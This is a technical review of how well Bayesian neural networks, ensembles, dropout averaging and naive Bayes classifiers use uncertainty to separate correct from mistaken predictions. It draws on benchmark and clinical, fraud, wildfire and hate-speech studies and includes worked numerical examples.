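Advocates of Bayesian methods argue that training an ordinary network selects one explanation of the data when many others fit as well, so the network's output can't distinguish a well-supported prediction from a lucky one. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, work through a simple example, a classifier with no inputs that estimates the share of positives from past counts. If the only past case was positive, the best-fitting estimate of the probability that the next case is positive is 1, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior on the share estimates 2/3.

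If a hospital has seen one patient with a rare combination of symptoms and 1,000 with a common one, all of them ill, the best-fitting estimate of the probability of illness is 1 for both groups. The same Bayesian formula gives 0.67 for the rare group and 0.999 for the common one. Mistakes are more likely in the rare group, so the Bayesian probabilities here are more cautious and also better at separating correct classifications from mistaken ones.

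A general result also supports the argument. If the prior correctly describes how the true weights arise and the average is exact, the predictive probabilities are calibrated on average over all the problems the prior allows, and no other rule using the same data has a better expected Brier score.

Being Bayesian should help most when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained networks on 500 handwritten digits and measured how well entropy distinguished new digits from four other kinds of image, such as clothing and Japanese characters. The AUROC, averaged over the four, was 0.47 for a plain network and 0.86 for a Bayesian one that averaged over 500 weight settings. The Bayesian network also classified more digits correctly (93% against 84%). With 5,000 training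 digits, the AUROCs were 0.79 for the plain network and 0.96 for the Bayesian one.

The advantage looks less general in their other experiment, which used 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Both networks started from weights pretrained on a much larger image collection, and the Bayesian network centred its prior on those weights. The average AUROCs were 0.90 for the plain network and 0.91 for the Bayesian one, so most of the gap disappeared once the plain network had the same prior information. Raina and Schmah describe the plain digit network's training as approximate maximum likelihood, which suggests that part of the earlier gap came from overfitting that a simple penalty on large weights might also have reduced. Both experiments measured the detection of foreign images, not of mistakes on ordinary ones.

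### Where the argument can break down

The general result assumes an exact posterior, a suitable prior and a model class that contains the true distribution, but neural networks in practice have none of these.

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, call the usual approximations to the posterior "rather crude". One of their examples is a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, so only their product matters. If a product of about 1 fits the data, the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1) all fit equally well, and the posterior consists of two curved ridges. An approximation that gives each weight an independent bell curve centred on 1 can't follow a ridge. Wide curves often produce pairs such as (1.5, 1.5), whose product of 2.25 fits badly, so the approximation has to become narrow.

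A narrow approximation does no harm in the tiny network, because every point on the ridges gives the same predictions. In a larger network, it can be one reason the sampled networks disagree too little, which makes $s$ too small. Kobialka and colleagues are more hopeful about long-run sampling, and show that surplus units make the posterior less fragmented. This helps explain why sampling has worked better in large networks than many researchers expected.

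In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) try to restore some of the missing structure while still using variational inference. They write each table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables and place the bell curves on those. Weights that share an entry in the smaller tables then vary together, and the model needs far fewer parameters. They tested it on predicting deaths in intensive care from 44 measurements and ranked predictions by mutual information. The AUPR-Error was 0.54 for their network, 0.41 for ordinary variational inference, 0.24 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.15 for a single plain network.

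The last of those figures is an artefact of scoring a single network by mutual information. A single network has no disagreement, so its mutual information is zero for every patient, all its predictions tie, and its AUPR-Error is simply its error rate. The same happens in their test on film reviews, where the plain network's accuracy and AUPR-Success are both 0.812. The comparison did not include the plain network's own confidence, which anyone would use in practice. AUPR-Error also rises with the number of mistakes, and the new network was worse than the plain one at telling patients who died from those who survived, with an AUROC of 0.895 against 0.922. The results support the claim that this posterior is better than the ordinary variational one, though one would want to see the error rates of both.

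The choice of prior matters most where data are scarce, which is also where a Bayesian approach is supposed to help most. In the counting example of Grefsrud and colleagues, a prior concentrated on shares of exactly 0 and 1 gives a probability of 1 with no spread after a single positive case, which is as overconfident as the best-fitting estimate. In neural networks, the priors are on weights, and it is hard to work out what a given prior implies about an unusual patient's probability of disease. Kobialka and colleagues defend the common bell-curve prior, but they find that in networks with many surplus units the posterior of each weight stays close to its prior, so more data doesn't necessarily reduce the prior's influence on individual weights.

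Finally, every network in the posterior may make the same mistake. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients on a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. Any network that fits the training data well will probably use the mark. If a healthy patient is scanned on that machine, thirty sampled networks may all give a probability of disease of about 0.97, and so will their average. Collecting more scans from the same hospital would make this worse, because the posterior would concentrate further on networks that use the mark, so $s$ would shrink and averaging would change the prediction even less.

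### Dropout averaging in the FD-Shifts benchmark

FD-Shifts was an early large attempt to measure how much these problems matter. Jaeger and colleagues built the benchmark in 2022 to compare confidence scores from research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other's. They trained image classifiers on six datasets, then tested them on new images of the same kind and under several types of distribution shift. The shifts included 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, new subtypes of known classes, and classes absent from training. The Bayesian method they tested was Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 passes per image.

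For their smaller, convolutional networks, the AURC × 1,000 (lower is better) included these results:

| Test images | Plain softmax | Averaged softmax | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 282 |
| iWildCam (wild animals) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| iWildCam, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 71.0 |
| CAMELYON (tissue samples) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 |
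| CAMELYON, shifted | 143 | 151 | 164 |

Averaging lowered AURC on all six datasets when the test images resembled the training images. The reduction was only 5% on CIFAR-100 but about 30% on the tissue samples. Averaging also helped on most of the shifts that kept the original classes. The exception was the shifted tissue samples, the test most similar to using a model in a hospital where it wasn't trained.

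Comparing the AURC of plain and averaged softmax doesn't isolate how well each separates correct from mistaken classifications, because AURC also depends on accuracy. Dropout made the classifier more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so some of averaged softmax's advantage on those datasets comes from making fewer mistakes.

The last two columns are easier to compare because both scores rank the predictions of the same averaged classifier. Mutual information was worse than averaged softmax in every row. In theory, it should at least have done well on unfamiliar classes, where epistemic uncertainty is high. On one set of foreign photographs shown to the CIFAR-100 network, it did better than averaged softmax, with an AURC of 302 against 318, but on the wild animals it did worse, with 218 against 180. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that the measures' performance gave no clear way to tell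 aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

They repeated the tests with a larger vision transformer, pretrained on a big image collection. Averaging again helped on five of the six ordinary test sets, but on shifted data the results were poor:

| Shifted test images | Plain softmax | Averaged softmax |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, new subtypes | 70.0 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.77 | 18.2 |
| BREEDS (animals and objects), new subtypes | 105 | 108 |
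| iWildCam, shifted | 70.6 | 145 |
| CAMELYON, shifted | 62.5 | 304 |

We can't tell from AURC alone whether the transformer with dropout ranked its predictions badly or got many more of them wrong. Either way, a hospital that switched to it for safety would have been worse off on the unfamiliar tissue samples. These results apply to dropout, which takes the least compute of the common approximations, and may not hold for ensembles or long-run sampling.

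### Separating better ranking from better predictions

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the ranking. They trained ensembles of ten networks on four image datasets and let either one network or the whole ensemble make the predictions. In both cases they could rank the predictions by the uncertainty of the one network or of the ensemble. Their score is the average accuracy among accepted predictions as the share accepted goes from 50% to 100%:

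| Predictions from | Ranked by | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Its own entropy | 87.5% |
| One network | Entropy of the ensemble's average | 88.1% |
| Ensemble | Mutual information | 90.1% |
| Ensemble | Entropy of the ensemble's average | 90.2% |

The first two rows have the same predictions, so the gain of 0.6 points comes entirely from better ranking. This gain is several times larger than the variation between repeated runs. Using the ensemble's predictions as well adds another 2.1 points, mostly because they are correct more often. A hospital that can run ten networks should therefore use them to make the diagnosis, with better ranking as a secondary benefit.

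Mutual information was again slightly worse than entropy for the ensemble's predictions. But for a single network's predictions, the best scores, which reached 88.2%, measured how far that network disagreed with the other nine. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that an uncertainty measure should match the model that makes the prediction. This makes sense, because a single network's probability leaves out the disagreement that an ensemble's average already takes into account.

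For variational networks, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, provide a similar comparison with modern architectures. They started from networks with a bell curve for each weight. One version of each network used only the centres of the curves, and another averaged the outputs from four random draws. ImageNet and the two CIFAR datasets are collections of photographs, and the other tests ask questions about images. All the figures are percentages:

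| Test | ECE, centres only | ECE, four draws | AURC, centres only | AURC, four draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 1.6 | 6.26 | 6.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 5.84 | 6.14 |
| NLVR2 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 5.61 | 5.55 |
| VQAv2, BEiT-3 model | 3.8 | 2.2 | 7.67 | 7.76 |
| VQAv2, ViLT model | 7.7 | 2.1 | 10.53 | 10.87 |

Averaging improved calibration in all six tests, often by more than half, but AURC got worse in four of them. This is partly because using only four draws adds noise to every probability, and accuracy dropped by 0.3 to 0.6 points in five of the six tests.

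In the same experiment, averaging had a benefit that AURC does not capture. Wieczorek and colleagues also measured the largest share of each model's predictions that a user could accept while keeping the error rate among them at or below 0.5%. Averaging four draws raised this share in five of the six tests, including from 7% to 10% on ImageNet and from 2% to 11% for the ViLT model. Averaging therefore seems to have lowered the models' confidence in some of the mistakes they made with near certainty, even where it made the overall ranking slightly worse. For a user who will act only on the safest predictions, this could matter more than the overall ranking, though a share measured at such a low error rate depends on few mistakes.

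Wieczorek and colleagues' own method avoids random draws. It calculates how the uncertainty in the weights changes the mean and variance of the signals at each layer, which gives the average in a single pass. This version had a lower AURC than the centres alone in all six tests, for example 2.16 against 2.42 on CIFAR-100. It was also at least as accurate in each test, so again the lower AURC doesn't come purely from better ranking.

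The improvement depended on fitting scaling factors for the variances at several layers, using held-out data. With these factors, the average AURC over the six tests was 6.20. Without them, it was 6.46, slightly worse than the 6.39 obtained from the centres alone. The posterior contained useful information about which inputs were doubtful, but the calculated variances were too inaccurate to use without scaling.

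An earlier method of the same type used one factor for all the variances and didn't improve the ranking. Wieczorek and colleagues attribute this to the common factor, which leaves the order of the uncertainties unchanged. A common factor does preserve the order of the variances, but it can change the order of the resulting confidences. Multiplying both values of $s$ in the earlier example by 0.3 would give patient A a confidence of 0.93 and patient B 0.88, which reverses their order. A more convincing part of their explanation is that the earlier method's approximations kept the mean signals identical to those in the plain network until the final layer.

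### Confidence far from the training data

All of these tests used real images, for which nobody knows the true probability of each class. Grefsrud and colleagues instead generated artificial data from known formulas. Each case was a point on a plane, and its distance from the centre determined how likely it was to belong to each class. They compared six methods, trained on between 250 and 10,000 points:

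- an ensemble of networks, and a variant with a modified training objective
- Monte Carlo dropout
- evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities
- a Gaussian process, which places a prior directly on functions instead of on weights
- a Dirichlet process mixture, which models where the points of each class lie

All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where training points were plentiful. Far outside that region, none of the four deep-learning methods became consistently uncertain. Most gave probabilities close to 1 with almost no posterior spread, while the Gaussian process returned to about 0.5 with a large spread. The mixture model's uncertainty was also high, but its probabilities drifted towards 1 as the training set grew, which Grefsrud and colleagues suspect was a numerical fault.

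The networks behave this way because they are built from rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Far enough in any direction, a network of such units becomes a straight-line function. Its score then keeps moving away from zero with distance, and the squeezing curve turns such a score into a probability of almost exactly 0 or 1. Averaging many such networks gives roughly the share that went to 1, so if the networks disagreed, the average would fall between 0 and 1 and indicate doubt. In almost every run they all went the same way, so the whole model class shared the mistake and averaging couldn't correct it.

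Replacing ReLU with a bounded function sometimes increased the spread far from the data without reducing accuracy, but not reliably across datasets and training set sizes. Grefsrud and colleagues also tried a dataset in which the two classes were identical, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the Gaussian process, the mixture model and evidential deep learning gave about 0.5, but the other deep-learning methods did not. The spread for evidential deep learning was still close to zero there, so it could not have been used to tell that the points were far from the data.

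They warn against generalising from three simple datasets. The formulas for the two main datasets give another reason for caution, because they imply that a point at a distance of 100 belongs to the more widely scattered class with odds of more than a billion to one. A network that confidently predicted that class would have been right. The experiment is good evidence that the networks' confidence doesn't reflect how much data supports it, but it didn't test whether confidence separates mistakes from correct predictions, since it didn't compare the two.

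### Graphical networks and repeated evidence

Graphical Bayesian networks usually have fixed numbers in their tables, so errors in their probabilities tend to have a different cause. Each missing arrow in the diagram represents an independence assumption, and some of these assumptions are false.

Naive Bayes is the simplest such network and makes the most assumptions. It has an arrow from the disease to each finding and none between the findings, so it assumes that the findings are independent once one knows whether the patient is ill. One can then multiply the initial odds of disease by a likelihood ratio for each finding, which is the probability of the finding in ill patients divided by its probability in healthy ones.

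Suppose the odds of disease start even and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Suppose the patient's record then lists the same finding three times under different names. The correct probability is still 0.80, but naive Bayes multiplies by 4 three times and gets odds of 64 to 1, or 0.985. One in five of these patients is healthy, but naive Bayes implies that only one in 65 is.

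The predicted class is still right as often as before, because counting evidence again pushes the odds further in the same direction. A mistake arises when additional evidence favors the other class. If the same patient also has a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1/10, the correct odds are 4 to 10, a probability of 0.29. Naive Bayes gives odds of 6.4 to 1, a probability of 0.86, and confidently predicts the wrong class.

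Monti and Cooper (2013), in *A Bayesian Network Classifier that Combines a Finite Mixture Model*, argue that naive Bayes has a good reputation partly because researchers judge it by accuracy alone. They add that its poor calibration matters when some mistakes are more serious than others. For example, a doctor who would operate only above a probability of 0.9 should not operate at 0.80 but would at 0.985.

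Repeated evidence can also damage separation when some findings are repeated more than others. If every finding appeared three times, the network would multiply every score by 3 (starting from even odds), which would leave the ranking unchanged, and a temperature of 3 would restore the correct probabilities. Usually, though, only some findings are repeated. If one patient has the tripled finding and another has two independent findings with likelihood ratios of 4 and 3, the correct probabilities are 0.80 and 0.92, but naive Bayes gives 0.985 and 0.92. The first patient's diagnosis then looks safer although it is more likely to be wrong, and no increasing function of $p$ can correct the order.

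The network's structure has to change, because placing distributions over the table entries and averaging would leave the same arrows missing. Monti and Cooper add a hidden variable with arrows to all the findings, so that the network can represent findings that tend to occur together for reasons other than the disease.

Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues took a more favourable view of graphical networks in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013), based on work from the 1990s. They tested three networks for liver and bile diseases, with between 42 and 245 variables. On average, the networks gave a disease a probability of 0.73 when it was present and gave its absence a probability of 0.97 when it was absent.

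These averages group cases by their true condition, not by whether the prediction was right, so the difference between them doesn't measure how well the probabilities separate correct from mistaken classifications. Henrion and colleagues attribute the difference to prevalence, because they deliberately included far more ill patients than the networks' priors implied. A rough calculation supports this explanation. A calibrated network's average probability of disease equals the share of patients who have it, and the two averages are consistent with calibration if one patient in ten is ill. If a larger share of the test patients are ill, the network will underdiagnose.

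A more serious limitation is that they used the large network both to extract the three smaller ones and to generate the test cases. The large network's independence assumptions were therefore true of the test cases by construction, so the test could not have detected evidence being counted more than once.

They mainly found that adding large random errors to the networks' tables reduced the average probability of the true diagnosis only modestly. They explain part of this with an example. One system always gives a disease a probability of 0.7, which is its true probability. Another gives 1 or 0.4 at random, each half the time. The average probability of the true diagnosis is 0.58 for both. But at a threshold of 0.5, the first system is right 70% of the time and the second only 50%, and the second system's certain diagnoses are wrong in three cases out of ten. The Brier score is 0.21 for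 the first and 0.30 for the second. Robustness by this measure is therefore weak evidence that a system's probabilities are calibrated or can be used to find its mistakes.

More recent clinical work reports discrimination and calibration separately. In *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026) turned each continuous measurement into a yes-or-no finding, such as whether glucose was above a certain level, and applied naive Bayes. The AUROC for telling ill patients from healthy ones was 0.80 for diabetes (768 records), 0.98 for breast cancer (569) and 0.92 for heart disease (918).

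The breast cancer data contain repeated evidence, since nine of the 30 measurements describe the radius, perimeter or area of cell nuclei, and a large nucleus will usually score high on all three. Naive Bayes still discriminated best on this dataset, which fits the argument that repeated evidence often doesn't change the predicted class. However, Garcia and colleagues found that recalibration improved the probabilities on all three datasets. They used beta calibration, which fits a flexible curve to $p$ and normally keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it would not change the AUROCs. Those AUROCs measure how well the probabilities separate ill patients from healthy ones, rather than correct diagnoses from mistaken ones.

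## What have studies found when they split uncertainty by outcome?

Few studies report uncertainty separately for true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. These studies agree that mistakes are more uncertain on average than correct predictions. They also suggest that false positives are easier to flag than false negatives, but this depends heavily on which correct predictions one compares the false negatives with.

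### Referral in eye screening

In an early medical example, Leibig and colleagues tested networks for diabetic eye disease on 53,576 photographs, about 73% of which showed no disease. One network was built to detect any disease and another to detect moderate or worse disease.

Leibig and colleagues found more posterior spread among mistakes, but their plot pools the four outcomes into two groups. In another pair of plots, of spread against the ordinary single-pass probability, high probabilities of disease came only with small spreads, while low probabilities came with a wide range of spreads. Spread may therefore differ between the predicted classes. They suggest that health is a less clear-cut category than disease because healthy people vary so much.

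Their main test was referral. After they set aside the 20% of photographs with the most spread, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% after setting aside a random 20%. The AUROC for telling diseased from healthy eyes also rose. The second source in this table is Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs:

| Photographs | Disease to detect | AUROC, none referred | AUROC, 30% referred |
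|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Any | 0.889 (0.885 to 0.892) | 0.918 (0.914 to 0.922) |
| Original source | Moderate or worse | 0.927 (0.924 to 0.930) | 0.956 (0.953 to 0.959) |
| Messidor | Any | 0.936 (0.922 to 0.949) | 0.968 (0.956 to 0.978) |
| Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 (0.943 to 0.967) | 0.978 (0.967 to 0.988) |

Messidor was a fair test on unfamiliar data but not a demanding one, because the networks did better on it than on data from the original source.

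The AUROC after referral is also an indirect measure of separation. It can fall even when referral removes mostly mistakes, because a larger share of the remaining diseased eyes may be ones the network missed with near certainty. This may partly explain why, for detecting any disease, referral based on the single-pass probability did worse than random referral until about 30% of cases had been referred. Leibig and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration.

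Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, used the same approach for seven types of skin lesion. They report that referring uncertain cases to doctors improved accuracy for five types. Those five do not include melanoma, the most dangerous type, so referral can improve overall accuracy without improving it for the class that matters most.

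### Comparing mistakes with the right group

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, report all four outcomes for a non-Bayesian model. It is a language network with 18 outputs, each trained to predict the labels of one of the 18 people who together labelled 27,665 social-media posts as hate speech or not. The model's prediction is the majority vote of its outputs. Usually three people labelled each post, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches their majority label.

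Their measure of uncertainty is the variance of the votes. If a share $q$ of the outputs votes "hateful", the variance is $q(1-q)$, which ranges from 0 to 0.25. Its mean was 0.049 for correct predictions and 0.170 for mistakes. By outcome, the means were:

| True label | Predicted hateful | Predicted not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.140 (true positives) | 0.141 (false negatives) |
| Not hateful | 0.199 (false positives) | 0.040 (true negatives) |

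A moderator who reads the model's output knows a post's predicted label but not its true label. Mistaken predictions had more uncertainty than correct ones, by 0.059 among the posts predicted hateful and 0.101 among the others. But uncertainty was almost the same for the hateful posts that the model caught (0.140) and those it missed (0.141). Someone who made only that second comparison would wrongly conclude that uncertainty is useless for finding missed hate speech.

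The pooled gap of 0.121 is larger than the gap in either column because about 91% of the correct predictions are true negatives, a share inferred from the means.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest treating a very uncertain negative prediction as positive, since it is "very likely" to be a false negative. The four means don't establish this. They imply, together with the model's precision and recall of about 60% each, that there are roughly 15 true negatives for every false negative, so even the most uncertain negatives could be mostly right. Because the uncertainty is calculated from the vote share alone, the proposal amounts to lowering the threshold from half the votes to a smaller share, and the study can't show whether spread adds anything to the predicted probability. The study also gives no intervals for the means and doesn't test the hate-speech model on posts from another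 site.

### Rare positives in fraud detection

Hirnschall (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Bayesian GANs with Log-Signatures for Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection*, applied a Bayesian neural network to payments from BankSim, a simulator that imitates a Spanish bank's records. Of the 594,643 simulated transactions, 7,200 are fraudulent. The network learns from a few labelled payment histories, many unlabelled ones, and artificial ones generated by a second network. Hirnschall sampled the network's weights with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo and measured uncertainty as the width of the interval containing the middle 90% of the resulting fraud probabilities.

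At all five training-set sizes, false positives and false negatives had much wider intervals on average than true positives and true negatives. False alarms therefore had much wider intervals on average than true alarms, which is the comparison an investigator needs. Hirnschall charts the average widths but doesn't report how many transactions each group contains.

The failure AUROC, with predictions ranked by interval width, was 0.873 with 2,595 labelled transactions and 0.935 with 25,946. These high values pool the two predicted classes. The published figures imply a test set of about 57,700 transactions, including about 640 frauds, and the accuracy measures for the largest training set suggest around 360 mistakes. More than 99% of the correct predictions would then be true negatives. The failure AUROC therefore mainly compares mistakes with ordinary payments, most of which probably have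 a fraud probability near 0, where intervals are bound to be narrow. It would hardly change if the widths failed to separate true alarms from false ones. Even at 0.935, more than 3,700 correct predictions would on average have wider intervals than a given mistake.

Hirnschall doesn't report the failure AUROC of the averaged probability, so it is unclear whether that probability alone would have separated correct from mistaken classifications as well as the intervals did. The improvement with more labels is also hard to interpret, because the better-trained networks made different mistakes. The published AUROCs have no margins of error.

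Hirnschall tested the classifier on a random tenth of the same simulated transactions and doesn't mention keeping each customer's payments on one side of the split. Hirnschall acknowledges that fraudsters change their tactics, but didn't test the classifier under the distribution shift this can cause.

### Overlap in one class of wildfire forecasts

Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues compared several methods on the same task in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025). Their networks use 45 days of weather, vegetation and other data to predict whether a fire will start the next day in a given square kilometre around the Mediterranean. They trained the networks on data from 2006 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2021 and 2022. For each fire, they drew two examples without a fire, each at least 62 km from any known ignition point.

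The methods were Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, and variational inference. Kondylatos and colleagues ran each with and without an extra component that estimates how noisy the score is for each input. They also tried that component alone, in a network with fixed weights. Uncertainty was the variance of the sampled probabilities, and the failure AUROCs were:

| Method | Without noise component | With noise component |
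|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | not reported | 0.658 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.723 | 0.716 |
| Ensemble | 0.794 | 0.785 |
| Variational inference | 0.781 | 0.809 |

In plots of the uncertainties, correct and mistaken predictions separated clearly for the ensemble and variational inference. For Monte Carlo dropout and the fixed-weight network, they separated well in the no-fire class but overlapped in the fire class. Kondylatos and colleagues conclude that dropout is inadequate for this task and that a model needs to include epistemic uncertainty.

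They don't say whether "class" in these plots means the true class or the predicted one, and the overlap means something different in each case. If it is the predicted class, a forecaster using dropout couldn't tell true fire warnings from false ones. If it is the true class, the overlap is between fires the model predicted and fires it missed. The hate-speech model showed no difference in that comparison, although its uncertainty was informative within both predicted classes. With this reading, the good separation in the no-fire class would also match the hate-speech results, where the means were 0.040 and 0.199. But it can't explain why the other two methods did better.

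The failure AUROCs are easier to compare than usual because the published precision and recall imply an error rate of about 15% for every method. But with the noise component, false positives made up about 60% of variational inference's mistakes, compared with about 45% of dropout's. If false positives are easier to flag, this difference would give variational inference some advantage. It can't fully explain variational inference's result, since the ensemble did nearly as well with about 45% false positives among its mistakes.

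Kondylatos and colleagues didn't rank the same predictions by their averaged probability, and their AUROC comparison leaves out the ordinary network's confidence, so we can't tell how much of the separation comes from spread and how much from $p$. They also give no intervals. Testing on later years is a mild test under shift, but without a comparable test on the training years, we can't tell whether separation got worse. The artificial balance of the data is a bigger difference from real use, because the full records contain about two million examples without a fire for each one with a fire.

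They map two fires for which the uncertainty was what a forecaster might hope for. Before the August 2021 fire on the Greek island of Evia, which burned about 50,000 hectares, the variational network predicted high danger with low uncertainty. Near Madrid in July 2022, it predicted fairly low danger where a fire then started, but with high uncertainty. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often missed fires come with high uncertainty.

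### False positives and false negatives in cancer scans

Biswas, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the two kinds of mistake most directly, in *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models*. A PET/CT scan combines an image of the body's structure with an image of where a radioactive tracer collects, often in tumours. Their model, an ensemble of five networks, classifies each voxel (a small block of the scan) as lesion or not. They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and analysed it on 247 validation scans.

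For each scan, they took the median uncertainty of the voxels in each outcome group. Correctly classified voxels had the lowest medians, false negatives had higher ones, and false positives had the highest. They then calculated two failure AUROCs per scan, one for false positives and one for false negatives. The AUROCs for false positives were significantly higher (p < 0.0001), though the paper shows the distributions only in a plot. Analysing each scan separately was sound, because neighbouring voxels are far from independent.

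Biswas and colleagues conclude that uncertainty identifies false positives better than false negatives. But they left out the true negatives, which vastly outnumber the other voxels, so both AUROCs compare mistakes with true positives. This is the right comparison for false positives but not for false negatives, which a radiologist has to tell from true negatives.

Analyzing the hate-speech results the same way would lead to the same conclusion. False positives had 0.059 more uncertainty than true positives, while false negatives had only 0.001 more. But false negatives had 0.101 more uncertainty than true negatives. The scan medians suggest the same, since true negatives were among the least uncertain voxels. An AUROC against true negatives might therefore have been much higher, although each scan contains so much healthy tissue that most of the flagged voxels could still be false alarms.

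Counting voxels also mixes two kinds of mistake. A false negative voxel can be part of a slightly misdrawn edge or of a tumour that the model missed entirely, which is much more serious. An analysis by lesion would separate the two. In the example scans, uncertainty was mainly at the edges of correctly detected lesions, but it extended throughout missed lesions and false alarms.

Biswas and colleagues also trained new networks with the uncertainty map as an extra input. On 321 held-out scans, the average missed volume fell from 13.6 to 9.3, while the falsely marked volume rose from 2.0 to 4.8. On 200 scans from another source, the missed volume fell from 17.9 to 11.4, while the falsely marked volume rose from 5.6 to 17.9. This suggests that the map contains information about missed tumour, but lowering the original ensemble's threshold would also have reduced the missed volume and increased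 the falsely marked volume, and Biswas and colleagues don't report how the two approaches compare.

They didn't repeat the analysis of uncertainty by outcome on either of these sets. The validation scans they used for it weren't fully independent, because they had also used those scans to help decide when to stop training the networks. They also didn't check whether mutual information separates mistakes better than the averaged probability does.

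### Why the two kinds of error differ

The five studies that this section covers in detail compare as follows:

| Study | Spread compared with averaged probability | Comparison within predicted class | Intervals | Test under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | Yes, for referral | Only indirectly | For AUROC after referral | Yes, but on easier photographs |
| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues | Impossible with their measure | Possible from the means | No | No |
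| Hirnschall | No | Possible from the chart | No | No |
| Kondylatos and colleagues | No | Unclear | No | Later years only |
| Biswas and colleagues | No | AUROC for false positives only | No, only significance tests | Not for this analysis |

In all of the studies, mistakes were more uncertain on average than correct classifications. In the hate-speech results, true negatives were both the least uncertain group and the most common. False positives were more uncertain than false negatives in the two studies that allow a numerical or statistical comparison, one on hate speech and one on cancer scans.

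Rare positives can produce this asymmetry even in a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose it tests 10,000 patients, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Predictive probability $p$ | Patients | Ill | Healthy | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 | 180 false negatives |
| 0.3 | 500 | 150 | 350 | 150 false negatives |
| 0.7 | 500 | 350 | 150 | 150 false positives |

All the false positives have a confidence of 0.7, while more than half of the false negatives have a confidence of 0.98. The classifier is confident about many of the patients it misses because so many people have $p = 0.02$ that a 2% illness rate produces 180 misses. Posterior spread would tend to show the same pattern, since it is usually smaller near 0 than near the threshold.

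The false positives in this example are more uncertain than the false negatives but harder to find. They have the same confidence as the true positives, so the failure AUROC among positive predictions is 0.5. Among negative predictions it is 0.71, because 45% of the false negatives have $p = 0.3$, compared with 4% of the true negatives. High average uncertainty in a group of mistakes therefore doesn't mean that a user can pick them out.

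Other explanations in the studies concern the data. Biswas and colleagues argue that their networks are conservative in marking tumour because the training set contains fewer scans with the tracer for prostate cancer, which tend to show more lesions. When Kondylatos and colleagues discarded the most uncertain cases, the share of fires among the rest fell for all the Bayesian methods and the ensemble, but not for the fixed-weight network. They infer that the networks have learned less about the conditions before fires because these vary more than conditions on other days. In hate speech detection, some false positives are posts that a third of the labellers considered hateful, so the model's uncertainty partly reflects disagreement among the labellers.

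None of the studies tested these explanations against the simpler one. A test would need to compare false positives and false negatives that have the same confidence. If the difference in spread disappeared, the distribution of $p$ would be enough to explain it. If false positives still had more spread, the sampled networks would disagree more about them for some other reason, such as the variety of the training examples. The studies of fraud, wildfires and cancer scans all calculated confidence and spread for every prediction, so this comparison would not require training another network.

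## What does it mean when the distributions do not separate?

Similar confidences for correct and mistaken predictions show only that confidence didn't distinguish between them in this test. They don't show that the classifier is inaccurate or that its probabilities are wrong. A classifier that gives every prediction the same confidence can be both accurate and calibrated, yet its failure AUROC is always 0.5.

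The distributions may fail to separate for several reasons. The classes may overlap in the inputs, or some reference labels may be wrong. The model may lack a feature it needs or rely on a misleading one. The data may have shifted since training, the probabilities may barely vary, or the test may contain too few mistakes to show whether the distributions separate. The right response depends on the reason. If a classifier diagnoses patients from scans, for example, more training scans won't help when patients with identical scans have different conditions, nor will a better model when the doctors' labels are wrong.

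### What the plot suggests

If both groups have confidences near 0.5 and the model gets nearly half of the patients wrong, the low confidence is justified, and the likely reasons are overlapping classes or a missing feature. If the model is right 90% of the time, it is badly underconfident, and one should zoom in on the plot before concluding that the groups overlap. If every mistake had a confidence of 0.51 and every correct prediction had 0.52, the groups would separate completely but look identical on a plot that runs from 0.5 to 1.

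If $p$ is near 0 or 1 in both groups, the number of mistakes matters more than the shape of the plot. A thousand predictions with an average confidence of 0.99 should include about ten mistakes. Twelve would be unremarkable, but 60 would mean that the model is overconfident or that many labels are wrong. Plotting one minus the confidence on a logarithmic scale also helps, because confidences of 0.99 and 0.9999 nearly coincide on an ordinary axis, even though a calibrated model makes mistakes 100 times as often at 0.99.

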